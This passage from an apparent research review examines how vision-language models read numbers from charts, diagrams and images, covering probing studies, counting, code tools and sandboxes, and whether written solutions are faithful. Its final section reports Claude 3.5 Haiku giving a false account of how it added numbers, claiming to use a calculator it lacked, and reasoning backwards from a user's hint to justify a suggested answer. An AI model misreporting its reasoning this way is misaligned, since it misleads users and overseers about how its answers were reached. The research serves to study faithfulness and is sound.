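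The effect is not universal, since GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B did as well on pictures as on typed text. GPT-5.2 did worse when the instruction was typed and the problem was a picture, and much worse when it had to copy out the text first, so separating reading from solving does not reliably help every model. Moving the instruction out of the picture was enough to lower Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score from 95% to 4.5%, so a single score is a poor measure of what a model can do.

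The appearance of the picture also affects accuracy. Changing only the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points, and handwriting gave the worst results. On questions about scientific articles, every model compared was far more accurate with page images than with extracted text (77.3% against 51.9% for GPT-5.2). The researchers think this is because models see many real document pages in training.

Their remedy uses the model as its own teacher:

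1. The model solves typed problems and writes out its steps.
2. The researchers keep the solutions with correct answers.
3. They pair each solution with a picture of the same problem.
4. They train the model to produce that solution from the picture.

With GSM8K problems, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its accuracy on typed text stayed at about 94%. The training changed only the language model, so the vision encoder must already have been passing on enough information. Training only the vision encoder gave 85.3% on pictures. Wrong solutions in the training data did little damage, which suggests that the model was mainly learning to write steps when it saw an image. The habit also carried over to other tests. After training on GSM8K, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on pictures of MMLU's knowledge questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0%.

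This result narrows the disagreement with supporters of written reasoning. Both sides recommend writing the values down before calculating, but they disagree about whether this makes up for a model's limited capacity in one pass or for its failure to turn what it sees into numbers it can use. A program would help in the same way, since a line such as `first = 37` also puts a value into the text. An improvement after switching to programs therefore does not prove that the model's arithmetic was at fault.

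### From the vision encoder to the language model

In a composition failure, the model starts with values that it can report when asked, or sometimes with values that it represents internally but cannot report. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, using scatter plots of up to 16 points, each a distinct combination of shape and colour at whole-number coordinates. The questions covered the position of a point, the distance between two points, the number of points, the highest or lowest point, and the average. Three open models got between 55% and 69% right.

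The researchers trained probes to read each point's coordinates from the models' internal vectors. In the vision encoder, the probes were 100% accurate for all three models. They were less accurate in the language model. Accuracy there dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, rose from layer to layer in Llama 3.2 but stayed below the encoder's level, and remained fairly high in InternVL3.

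The models' behaviour matched this. InternVL3 could list the coordinates almost perfectly, while LLaVA-OneVision and Llama fell to about 20% on crowded plots. Putting the correct coordinates in the prompt helped them a great deal but made little difference to InternVL3. Much of the loss in those two models therefore seems to happen where the vision encoder passes its output to the language model.

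A list of values does not always help, however. Tartaglini and colleagues also tested plots of 16 to 128 points with questions about correlation, clusters, curve type and outliers. Supplying the correct coordinates lowered accuracy on all of these tasks. Judging a trend from 128 pairs of numbers is probably harder than judging it from the plot. Training on up to 100,000 examples did not solve the original tasks either, and the best model reached 85.9%.

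The probe results need some caution because a probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, add that simple synthetic images make probing too easy, because a probe can score over 99% on them before the model has done any processing. A point on a plain white grid is a similarly easy target. The experiment with correct coordinates is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on probes.

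Reading a value can itself require a calculation. To read a bar, a model has to find the bar's height and the axis value at that height. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, two of the models in StateLens, on 5,932 questions about simple bar charts. Both read about 97% of the bars correctly. When the researchers changed only the axis scale, Qwen read both versions of the chart correctly in 72.0% of cases and InternVL in 84.9%.

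The researchers also mixed internal vectors from different charts. Suppose a bar reaches the second gridline on an axis with steps of 5, giving a value of 10. The researchers would take the vectors for a bar reaching the third gridline from one chart, and the vectors for an axis with steps of 10 from another. Both models then tended to favour 30, the value that the two changes imply together, although neither source chart had a bar of that value. The models therefore keep height and scale separate and combine them later, in the language model. The study covers only charts that both models read correctly, so it doesn't show how reading fails. But if the language model is still working out the second bar's value when it should be adding, a single forward pass has to do more than the Solve test requires.

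*Same Task, Different Circuits* compares how models handle pictures and text internally. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) made a picture version and a text version of each of five tasks. In one task, for example, the model counted either the bananas in an image or the word "banana" in a list. They then looked for each version's circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that reproduces most of the model's performance. On average, the two circuits shared only 18% of their components.

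The circuits still did similar work. The components that process the question and those that produce the answer were interchangeable between the two versions, but swapping the components that process the picture or the list ruined performance. The researchers found that the vectors for the image come to resemble the vectors for the equivalent text only in the later layers, too late for the rest of the calculation to use them well. Copying these later vectors back into earlier layers shrank the performance gap between picture and text by a third on average, with no training, which leaves the other two thirds to other causes.

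### Counting

Models are much worse at counting objects than at reading printed numbers. Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?*, tested six models on pairs of equations such as these:

```
7a + 3b = 33
1a + 10b = 43
```

The solution is a = 3 and b = 4. In the fully visual version, the picture shows seven apples and three bananas instead of 7a and 3b, so the model has to count the fruit to find the coefficients.

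| What the image shows | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Printed equations | above 97% with written steps |
| Icons for the unknowns, printed coefficients | 64% |
| Icons only, coefficients found by counting | below 12% |

The models counted 2 to 5 icons correctly 74% of the time, but 16 to 20 icons only 9% of the time. Each pair of equations has four coefficients, so a model that counted each one correctly 60% of the time would get all four right in only about 13% of cases. Poor counting alone could therefore explain the bottom row. The middle row is closer to a composition failure, since all the models could solve the printed equations, and the two that the researchers tested on recognising the icons did so over 90% of the time.

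Che and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts black dots in images of up to ten, a task it got right 76.1% of the time. They ran the model on an image with, say, three dots and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from an image with five, to see when the answer changed. Before layer 15, the count was in the vectors for the image. Between layers 15 and 22, it moved to the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The correct number became the model's top choice only in the last two layers, 27 and 28.

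This timing may help explain composition failures in the same model. If a count reaches the answer position around layer 22 of 28, few layers remain for adding a second count to it. If the model writes the first count down, it can use all 28 layers for the addition. Che and colleagues tested only counting, so this link is conjecture.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, built a small model from scratch to control what it was trained on. It learned to count characters in text up to 99, but black stones on a Go board only up to 49. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it got none right, although it knew all the number words. A probe could still find every stone in the encoder's vectors, even on boards with 120. For 50 to 99 items, the model could also judge with over 70% accuracy whether a board and a string of characters had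 the same number. The researchers conclude that the model perceives the quantity but can't connect it to a number word that it has never seen paired with a picture of that quantity. They report the same breakdown in Qwen3-VL-32B, along with some errors at earlier stages.

The probe detects one stone at a time and the researchers' software adds up the detections, so the result shows that the encoder can locate the stones but not that the model has their total. The comparison task is better evidence that the model has the total. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about counting objects and comparing lengths in *Why Vision Language Models Struggle with Visual Arithmetic?* They found that the vision encoder usually captures enough information but the language model often fails to decode it.

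### Printed numbers and measured numbers

StateLens and the multiplication benchmark of Balter and colleagues each make one half of the task trivial, so their results seem to conflict. The calculation in StateLens is the sum of two chart values, which nearly every model can do. In the multiplication benchmark, the numbers are clean printed digits, and models read them almost perfectly but failed at the calculation. Neither experiment measures how often each kind of failure occurs in ordinary use.

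One possible explanation is that models only need to read printed numbers, but must measure or count the values in charts and scenes. The fruit equations support this, since accuracy fell from over 97% to under 12% when icons replaced printed numbers. *GSM8K-V* (2025) also supports it. It turns the school word problems of GSM8K into drawings that show the quantities as signs, measurements, times and so on. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.7% of the problems as text and 59.1% as drawings, while people solved 91.2% of the drawings. GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy when Sun and colleagues gave it pictures of the typed problems. The contrast is large, though it is between different models.

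That explanation covers extraction failures better than composition failures. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points on printed text that it could copy out correctly, so a model that answers without written steps can still fail at composition when the numbers are printed. Pictures may have lowered most models' scores so little in the multiplication benchmark because those models answered immediately in both formats, so they had no written steps to lose.

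Choudhury and colleagues come closest to varying both the picture and the calculation. Going from two unknowns to three lowered accuracy from 98% to 70% on printed equations, and from 64% to 35% on problems with icons and printed coefficients. Hard enough mathematics therefore causes failures even when every number is printed, and having to interpret a picture lowers accuracy by a further 34 or 35 points at either level. The claim that most errors arise between the picture and the calculation holds for easy calculations on readable pictures, when the model answers immediately. Calculation becomes the main source of errors as the numbers grow, and reading the picture does as scenes become more crowded.

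### Error counts by type

Several groups have sorted wrong answers by cause, with very different results.

| Study | Task and model | Calculation errors as a share of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues | charts in videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% |
| Azmi and colleagues | school science problems with figures, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | seven models, typed text | 11.1% |
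| Sun and colleagues | seven models, images of text | 16.7% |
| Yoshida and colleagues | competition mathematics in text, Llama 3.3 70B | 23.2%, including algebra |
| Wang and colleagues | chart questions in StateLens, five small models | 1% to 23% (solving failures) |

Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-Rho*, attribute 63.5% of GPT-5.4's errors to misread figures and 28.8% to gaps in knowledge. Their problems are templates that software can redraw with new numbers, shapes or colours. GPT-5.4 solved 90.3% of the mathematics versions, but solved all ten versions for only 72.4% of the templates. Since every version uses the same method, a model that solves only some of them has probably misread a figure or miscalculated. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) tests reasoning about everyday scenes and attributes roughly 90% of the errors to perception and reasoning. The reasoning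 errors were mostly wrong rules and invented inferences, not miscalculations.

Studies report different shares of calculation errors partly because they categorize errors differently. Yoshida and colleagues found plain numerical mistakes in about 10% of the wrong solutions, but their combined class for arithmetic and algebra makes up 23.2% of the errors. A study that counted algebra separately would report a much smaller figure for arithmetic from the same solutions.

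The test also limits which errors can occur. A model cannot misread a chart in a text-only competition problem, and even a test with pictures may not require the model to read them. On *MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a set of university mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL scored 50.5% without the images and 40.9% with them. A low share of reading errors on such a test would not show that a model reads images well.

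The share of each type of error also shifts when a model improves. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 60 are misreadings and 10 are slips in calculation. If training removes 30 of the misreadings, the slips rise from 10% to 14% of the total, although their number has not changed. *ThinkWise* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift after training that rewards a model for attending to the picture. The share of perception errors fell by 8.4% and the share of calculation errors rose by 8.5%.

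None of the hand-sorted error counts includes a category for composition failures. A grader can only label a mistake that appears in the written answer, and a model that answers immediately gives only a wrong number. Some of the errors that Sun and colleagues counted as calculation errors on images are probably composition failures, since the same models often solved the same problems when the text was typed.

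## Does running code still improve accuracy?

The three views predict different things when a strong model gets a Python interpreter as its executor.

If neural networks are bad at calculating, as GeoQA argues, running code should improve accuracy wherever the arithmetic is long, in both typed problems and problems with pictures. If writing out the steps is enough, a model that already reasons at length should gain little from code, except on very large numbers. If most errors occur in getting values from the picture into the calculation, code should help because writing a program puts those values into the text. A model that wrote the same program and worked out the result itself would then do about as well as one that ran it.

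Code can do more than calculate, which makes these predictions hard to test. For a chart with bars of 37 and 52, it could do any of the following:

| Use of code | On the chart | What it can prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating | works out (52 − 37) / 37 | slips in arithmetic |
| Cropping or enlarging | cuts out the top of the second bar and magnifies it for the model | misreadings |
| Measuring | counts the pixels between the top of the bar and the gridlines | misreadings |
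| Redrawing | adds a line from the top of the bar to the axis | misreadings, or a missing construction line |

Measuring is a mixed case, because the software does exact arithmetic, but on pixels, and the result is a better reading.

### From word problems to pictures

Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced program-aided language models, or PAL, for text-only problems. The prompt shows a few problems solved with short Python programs, the language model writes a similar program for a new problem, and an interpreter runs it. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, solved 72.0% of the GSM8K word problems with programs and 65.6% with written steps. When Gao and colleagues replaced numbers in the problems with much larger ones, Codex still solved 61.2% with programs but only 23.1% with written steps. The problems needed the same reasoning, so the gap grew from 6 points to 38 almost entirely because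 of arithmetic. Program of Thoughts, which Chen, Ma and colleagues released the same month, works in much the same way and beat written reasoning by around 12% on average across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

VisProg and ViperGPT had applied the idea to images by 2023. According to *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026), both had a language model write Python code that called vision tools. VisProg gave GPT-3 example programs, while ViperGPT gave Codex the question and a list of available functions. Neural networks still did most of the visual processing, and the program determined which network to call and combined the results.

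Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) checked how much of ViperGPT's advantage came from the networks it called. One of these, BLIP-2, is a vision-language model that could answer the questions by itself. They found that ViperGPT's gains over BLIP-2 came from choosing a different set of tools for each benchmark, and that the gains disappeared when they gave ViperGPT a more general set. A high score for a system that writes code is therefore weak evidence that the code was responsible. Similarly, part of GeoQA's gain from programs came from extra tries at the answer.

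### Code that calculates

*VisTIRA* (Khaki, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of running code alone. Its system receives a picture of a mathematics problem and writes reasoning and a Python program. It then gets the program's output and continues until it has an answer. The code does the algebra and arithmetic, but the model has to read the picture without help.

The researchers made training examples by having GPT-4o solve photographed homework problems from a private collection called SnapAsk. The collection has no answer key, so they kept a problem only if GPT-4o's program and its written solution gave the same answer, which happened about half the time. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 147,948 of these examples. They also trained a second copy on the same problems, with written solutions in place of programs, to measure how much of the gain came from practice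 on homework alone.

| Model | Typeset problems (%) | Homework photos (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| Trained on written solutions | 58.1 | 34.2 |
| Trained to write and run programs | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, written reasoning only | 73.9 | not given |

Running programs raised the small model's accuracy by 2.9 points on the typeset problems and 3.8 points on the photos, compared with training on written solutions. Each test had 5,000 problems, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They are modest, though, and GPT-5 without code scored 13 points higher than the small model with code.

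The experiment may understate how much a calculator can help. The researchers dropped every problem on which GPT-4o's two methods disagreed, including those where GPT-4o made a mistake in its written arithmetic but the program got the right answer. They filtered the homework photos in the test set the same way.

### Code that describes the diagram

In *Learning Where Outcomes Change*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models geometry problems from MathVerse, which presents each problem in five versions that move information step by step from the text into the diagram. The models saw the diagram, a program that draws it, or both. The programs only draw the diagrams and don't calculate anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them with Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and the other models received them as text. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures.

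| Model | Diagram (%) | Program (%) | Both (%) | Gain over diagram (points) | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.9 | 18.4 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.4 | 51.2 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.9 | 46.8 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 3.2 | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3 | 89.1 | 93.0 | 0.7 | 9% |

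All six models did best with both. The models that were worst at reading the diagram generally gained the most, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the code mainly compensates for weak reading. The pattern is partly due to strong models having few errors left to fix. In five of the six models, the program removed between a fifth and about a third of the errors, with no clear trend.

The exception is Gemini, which also wrote the programs. It got its own reading of the diagram back as text, while the others got a second reading from a stronger model. When the three small models wrote their own programs and answered from those alone, without the diagram, they scored between 33% and 35%, 12 to 17 points lower than with Gemini's programs. The researchers point out that this doesn't show whether the small models misread the diagram or read it correctly and wrote bad code.

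The result supports the third view's claim that values help once they are in the text, if the text is accurate. When Guo and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to write such a program before reasoning, with the diagram still available, its average across nine geometry tests fell from 68.0% to 49.3%. Training on 18,302 worked examples raised the average to 69.6%, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, then raised it to 76.0%. Reinforcement learning always started from the model trained on code, so the last gain mixes the effects of the code and the extra training. The finished model writes the program as part of its answer and solves the problem without an outside solver.

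### Code that redraws the figure

Code can also add the extra lines that PGPSNet-v2 could not draw. In *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw such lines in SVG, a format that describes shapes as text. To join two corners of a figure, their system, SVGLM, writes the coordinates of both ends. Software draws the line on the original picture and returns the result to the model, which can draw again or answer.

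The researchers trained three small models on 8,000 drawing examples. For comparison, they trained copies of each model on 8,000 problems with written reasoning and no drawing. They tested the models on 1,244 geometry problems with pictures, from a benchmark built for problems that benefit from visual steps.

| Model | No extra training (%) | Trained on written reasoning (%) | Trained to draw (%) |
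| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 14.6 | 13.2 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 21.8 | 30.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.5 | 23.0 | 29.8 |

Drawing added 7 to 10 points over written reasoning, a larger gain than VisTIRA got from calculating, though on different tests. None of this gain came from a calculator. Better drawings can probably raise accuracy only so far, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the extra training scored only 34.0% when given the picture from the correct solution.

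### The same tool output as a picture and as text

Janjua and colleagues kept the vision tool the same and changed only the form of the output the model received. In one task, the model had to order points in a photograph by their distance from the camera, using a separate network's estimate of how near each part of the scene was. The model received this estimate either as a picture or as text. To produce the text, software divided the picture into a grid and wrote down each cell's position, its nearest and farthest values, and which neighbouring cells were in front of it.

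With the text version, GPT-5 Mini got 81.5% of the distance questions right, up from 52.4% with no tool. Across six tasks, models scored higher with text than with pictures of the same output, by an average of about 19 points for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 22 points for three small models. But the software also solved part of the problem itself. For questions about camera movement, it averaged the motion in each cell and wrote "left" or "right". For a jigsaw task, it calculated how well each candidate piece matched the edges of the gap, so the model had little to do but compare the scores.

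So exact calculation can raise accuracy before the model starts to reason. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three views. The software calculates, as the program view recommends, but it prevents reading errors.

### A sandbox for both calculating and cropping

A sandbox is a closed-off computer in which a model can run code and save files. In *VLM-in-Sandbox*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four models a sandbox and tested them on 6,350 questions from seven benchmarks. The models could calculate, crop, enlarge, measure pixels and draw on the image. The table shows accuracy without tools and with a plain sandbox, which adds every new image to the model's input. WeMath and MathVision contain mathematics problems with pictures, while V\*Bench contains questions about small details in high-resolution images.

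| Model | WeMath (%) | MathVision (%) | V\*Bench (%) | All seven tests (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62.6 → 62.8 | 41.1 → 44.1 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 65.8 → 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4 → 85.5 | 39.1 → 61.2 | 79.1 → 81.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.8 → 86.9 | 42.1 → 55.9 | 89.5 → 84.3 | 73.0 → 76.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 45.2 → 64.5 | 24.7 → 28.3 | 49.7 → 44.0 | 48.5 → 56.8 |

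The plain sandbox helped most on the mathematics tests because, according to Yang and colleagues, executable calculation is particularly useful there. Gemini gained 22 points on MathVision. On V\*Bench, where cropping ought to be most useful, two models lost 5 to 6 points.

This is plausible, but the sandbox also gave the models far more room to reason, since they could take up to 20 steps and used roughly ten times as many tokens as a single reply. Kurtulush found that writing out the steps can, on its own, raise scores on typed mathematics problems by more than 22 points. A fairer control than the single reply Yang and colleagues used would allow 20 steps without an interpreter.

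They also built a version of the sandbox that keeps new images as files and shows the model only the one or two it asks for. This version beat the plain sandbox on every test for every model, and on V\*Bench it also beat the models without tools. Both versions had the same tools, so the plain sandbox had probably lowered accuracy by filling the models' input with old image crops. For GPT-4.1-mini, the change corrected 302 wrong answers and made 142 correct ones wrong.

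Newer models still make many mistakes even when they can use tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 tasks about scientific images and lets them run code and inspect the images. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% to 59%. Every model had tools, so these results don't measure how much the tools helped, but they show that a model can inspect an image many times and still answer incorrectly.

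### The strongest models with and without tools

Anthropic ran its September 2026 models on the same questions with and without tools. The tools were an image cropper and a sandbox containing the image or document. In both settings, the models could reason at the highest effort level before answering, so the scores without tools measure their best performance with written reasoning alone.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
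| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chartography, specialist charts (%) | 29.6 → 83.0 | 36.6 → 84.2 | 42.6 → 86.2 |
| GDP.pdf, professional documents (%) | 83.4 → 85.5 | 82.7 → 87.1 | 85.4 → 85.1 |
| BenchCAD, 3D parts (overlap, 0 to 1) | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.437 → 0.843 |

On Chartography, tools more than doubled every model's score, and the model that scored lowest without them gained the most. Most of this gain probably came from reading the charts more accurately. The benchmark accepts any answer within a range that experts set for each chart, so small arithmetic errors often don't affect the score, and models this strong rarely make large ones on short calculations. Anthropic attributes the gain to the models' use of code to manipulate, analyse and crop images, which it found could be much more cost-effective than extra reasoning.

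The results on GDP.pdf point the same way. Its tasks involve dosage tables, contracts and quarterly filings, where most of the numbers are printed. Tools added 4.4 points to Fable 5's score, 2.1 to Opus 5's and nothing to Fable 5.1's. This is what we would expect if tools mainly help models measure things that have no printed value. But it is only weak evidence about calculators, because many of the tasks are about finding the right clause or figure.

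BenchCAD shows another benefit of running code. The model sees pictures of a mechanical part and writes a program that builds the part in three dimensions. The score is the volume shared by its part and the real one, divided by the total volume they cover together. The model writes a program with or without tools, but it needs tools to run the program, look at the result and correct it. Fable 5.1's score nearly doubled when it had tools.

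Running code does not make up for poor reading. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions that require precise calculation from old US Treasury bulletins. Claude Mythos 5 got 67.1% right when it could run code and was given the documents as extracted text. Claude Fable 5 got 57.9% when Databricks, which made the test, had it read the documents as images. Fable and Mythos are versions of the same model with different safeguards, but the two test setups also differed in other ways.

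The advantage of tools on Chartography is already shrinking. Tools raised Fable 5.1's score by 43.6 points, from 42.6% to 86.2%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 73.4% for the new model without tools, compared with 71.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 72.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It lists Fable 5.1 at 44.8%, slightly above the 42.6% in the earlier system card. Fable 5.2 would gain less than 27 points from tools even with a perfect score, and about 13 if it matched Fable 5.1's 86.2%.

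This gap has narrowed, as supporters of written reasoning predicted, but the reason may be better vision rather than better reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models improved in both. A model that sees a chart better needs to crop it less often, whatever it writes before answering.

### How to separate the calculator from better reading

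None of these comparisons changes only the calculator. VisTIRA comes closest, but its two models learned from different kinds of solutions as well as having different tools. A cleaner experiment would use one strong model and give it the same questions, with the same limit on tokens and steps, in five settings:

| Setting | What the model can do |
| --- | --- |
| A. Written steps | reason in words, with no tools |
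| B. Program, not run | write a program and work out its output itself |
| C. Program, run | run its program, but the sandbox does not contain the image |
| D. Crop only | crop and enlarge the image, but not run code |
| E. Full sandbox | run code that can also open the image |

The difference between B and A is the effect of writing the solution as a program. The model writes a program in both B and C, so the difference between them is the effect of exact calculation. The difference between D and A is the effect of a closer look. E adds measuring and redrawing to C, so the difference between them is mostly the effect of better reading, though the software also does arithmetic in those steps.

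Software that knows the correct values should generate the questions, as in Wang and colleagues' StateLens. The researchers could then repeat A, B and C with the correct values typed into the prompt, which removes reading errors. They could also use larger numbers, as Gao and colleagues did with GSM8K. The larger-number version should print the values on the bars, because otherwise longer numbers would also make the chart harder to read.

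If the program view is right, C should clearly beat B, and the gap should widen as the numbers grow. If written steps are enough, A, B and C should score about the same until the numbers become very long. If the third view is right, A, B and C should all beat a direct answer by about the same amount.

Existing results suggest that the outcome will depend on the type of question. On ordinary charts, C would probably beat B by a few points for a small model and by almost nothing for a strong one. On charts that need measuring, E would probably stay well ahead of C. On long multiplications, the calculator should help far more, at least for models that fail at them, such as GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro can already do them without a calculator, so having one would mainly save it time.

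## Does a written solution show how the answer was reached?

In 2021, Chen and colleagues complained that neural networks had difficulty showing their steps. General models now write out steps for almost any chart or geometry problem, but this resolves the complaint only if those steps produced the answer.

### Readable, correct and faithful

A written solution is readable if a person can follow it, correct if everything in it is true, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. These usually go together in a pupil's homework, but a model's output can have any one of them without the other two. The table gives three invented solutions for the two bars, whose true values are 37 and 52, an increase of 40.5%.

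| Property | What the model writes | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable only | "The bars are 37 and 54. The increase is 17, and 17 / 37 is 40.5%." | The model misread a bar and the division is wrong. The 40.5% came from a separate estimate inside the network. |
| Correct only | `(0x34 - 0x25) / 0x25`, so 40.5% | The model copied 40.5% from the user's question, then added a true calculation in hexadecimal, in which 0x34 is 52 and 0x25 is 37. |
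| Faithful only | "39 54 15 38.5" | The model misread both bars, subtracted, and divided 15 by 39, in a shorthand that few readers would recognise. |

A reader can judge from the text alone whether a solution is readable, and can use the chart and a calculator to check whether it is correct. But the text does not show whether the solution is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the network reached the answer. Researchers study this by examining the network's internal activity, or by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

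### The model's account of its own addition

In the clearest arithmetic case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

That explanation is readable and correct, but it isn't faithful to how the model got the answer. The circuit the researchers had traced combines an estimate of the sum's size with a looked-up last digit, without carrying a digit. They also traced the longer conversation and found the same features behind the 95, so asking for a one-word answer had not made the model switch to the school method.

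One explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal calculation gave the right next token, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Nothing in that process forces the written explanation to match the calculation.

This case covers only explanations written after the answer. The carried 1 appeared in the text after the 95, so it could not have influenced that answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, those tokens are part of its input when it produces the tens digit, and it might use them. Reasoning written before an answer therefore needs separate tests.

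### A real calculation, a guess and a calculation run backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three solutions in which the model wrote the steps before the answer. One required the square root of 0.64. The tracing showed that the model found the square root of 64, which is 8, and used it to get 0.8. The written steps matched this calculation, so the solution was faithful.

In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They add that their method could have missed something, such as a general preference for values near 1 or −1, where the cosine of a random angle is most likely to fall.

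In the remaining case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user wrote that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 5 × 0.8 = 4. Inside the network, the model had worked backwards, dividing the 4 from the user's hint by the 5 from the upcoming multiplication to get 0.8. The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which would have given 3.78.

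The researchers checked this by turning down the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, and the model moved away from 0.8. They also changed the hint. In the cosine problem, the written steps then led to whatever answer the new hint suggested. In the square-root problem, the model still found that the square root of 64 is 8 and always reached the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself. Anyone can repeat the hint experiment, because it needs no access to the network's internals.

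The tracing is harder to repeat and has several limits. It uses a stand-in for the real model that leaves part of the activity unexplained, so the model may have done a calculation that the tracing misses. It also takes the model's attention as given, so it shows that the model used the hint but not why. The researchers also chose prompts for which they already had a good idea of what they would find, which is easier than searching an ordinary solution for unfaithful steps.

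The analysis is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding how a model processes a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, while modern models can write thousands of words before answering. The three cases therefore show that one model from 2024 could write both faithful and unfaithful solutions, but not how often either happens.

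### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning without looking inside the network. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and recorded whether the answer changed. If the answer follows the altered text, the model was using the text.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model on addition, one from partway through its later training and one from the end. Each version wrote solutions to 100 problems, 64 with two-digit numbers and 36 with four-digit numbers. The earlier version got 90 right, and the final version got 97.

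The ten problems that the earlier version got wrong are the useful ones, because both versions solved them correctly when they answered without any written steps. For an invented example, take 47 + 36:

1. Ask the model for the sum with no written steps. It answers 83.
2. Give it flawed reasoning as if it had written it: "7 + 6 = 13, so write 3. 4 + 3 = 7." The carry is missing.
3. Let it finish. If it answers 73, it followed the text, and if it answers 83, it didn't.

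On all ten real problems, one version gave the wrong answer from the supplied reasoning. The finished version did so on seven and gave the correct answer on the other three.

So the models' answers usually matched the text, even though the models could do the sum without it. This is good evidence that written steps can determine an answer, although ten problems is a small sample. It is weaker evidence that the models followed the steps, because a model could get the same result by copying the wrong total if it already appeared somewhere in the reasoning. The three recoveries are also ambiguous. They count against the model because they suggest it ignored its text, but most users would want a model to notice a missing carry.

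When deleting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the result is even harder to interpret. Suppose the reasoning about the two bars reads "The first bar is 37 and the second is 52. The increase is 15," and someone deletes the second sentence. The model can subtract 37 from 52 again and still answer 40.5%, even though the deleted step may well have produced the answer the first time.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests more kinds of change on a larger scale, applying seven kinds at five points in solutions to 600 mathematics problems. Each model continues each of its 21,000 altered solutions eight times. The researchers used only problems that every model had solved, so that they could attribute later failures to the change. But this favours easier problems, where a model is most able to recover without its original steps.

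### Answers that hardly depend on the visual steps

Some vision-language models zoom in on parts of the picture while they reason, so their solutions alternate between text and image crops. The crops look like evidence of how the model reached its answer, because readers can see what it was looking at. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, relied on their crops.

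In each condition, they altered either the text or the crops of every solution and left the other part unchanged. In the first, GPT-4o inserted small mistakes into the text. In the second, software replaced each crop with a region of the same picture that barely overlapped the original. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. HR-Bench, like V\*Bench, asks about small details in large images.

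| Test | Model | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V\*Bench | DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| V\*Bench | Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | −13.25 | −0.75 |
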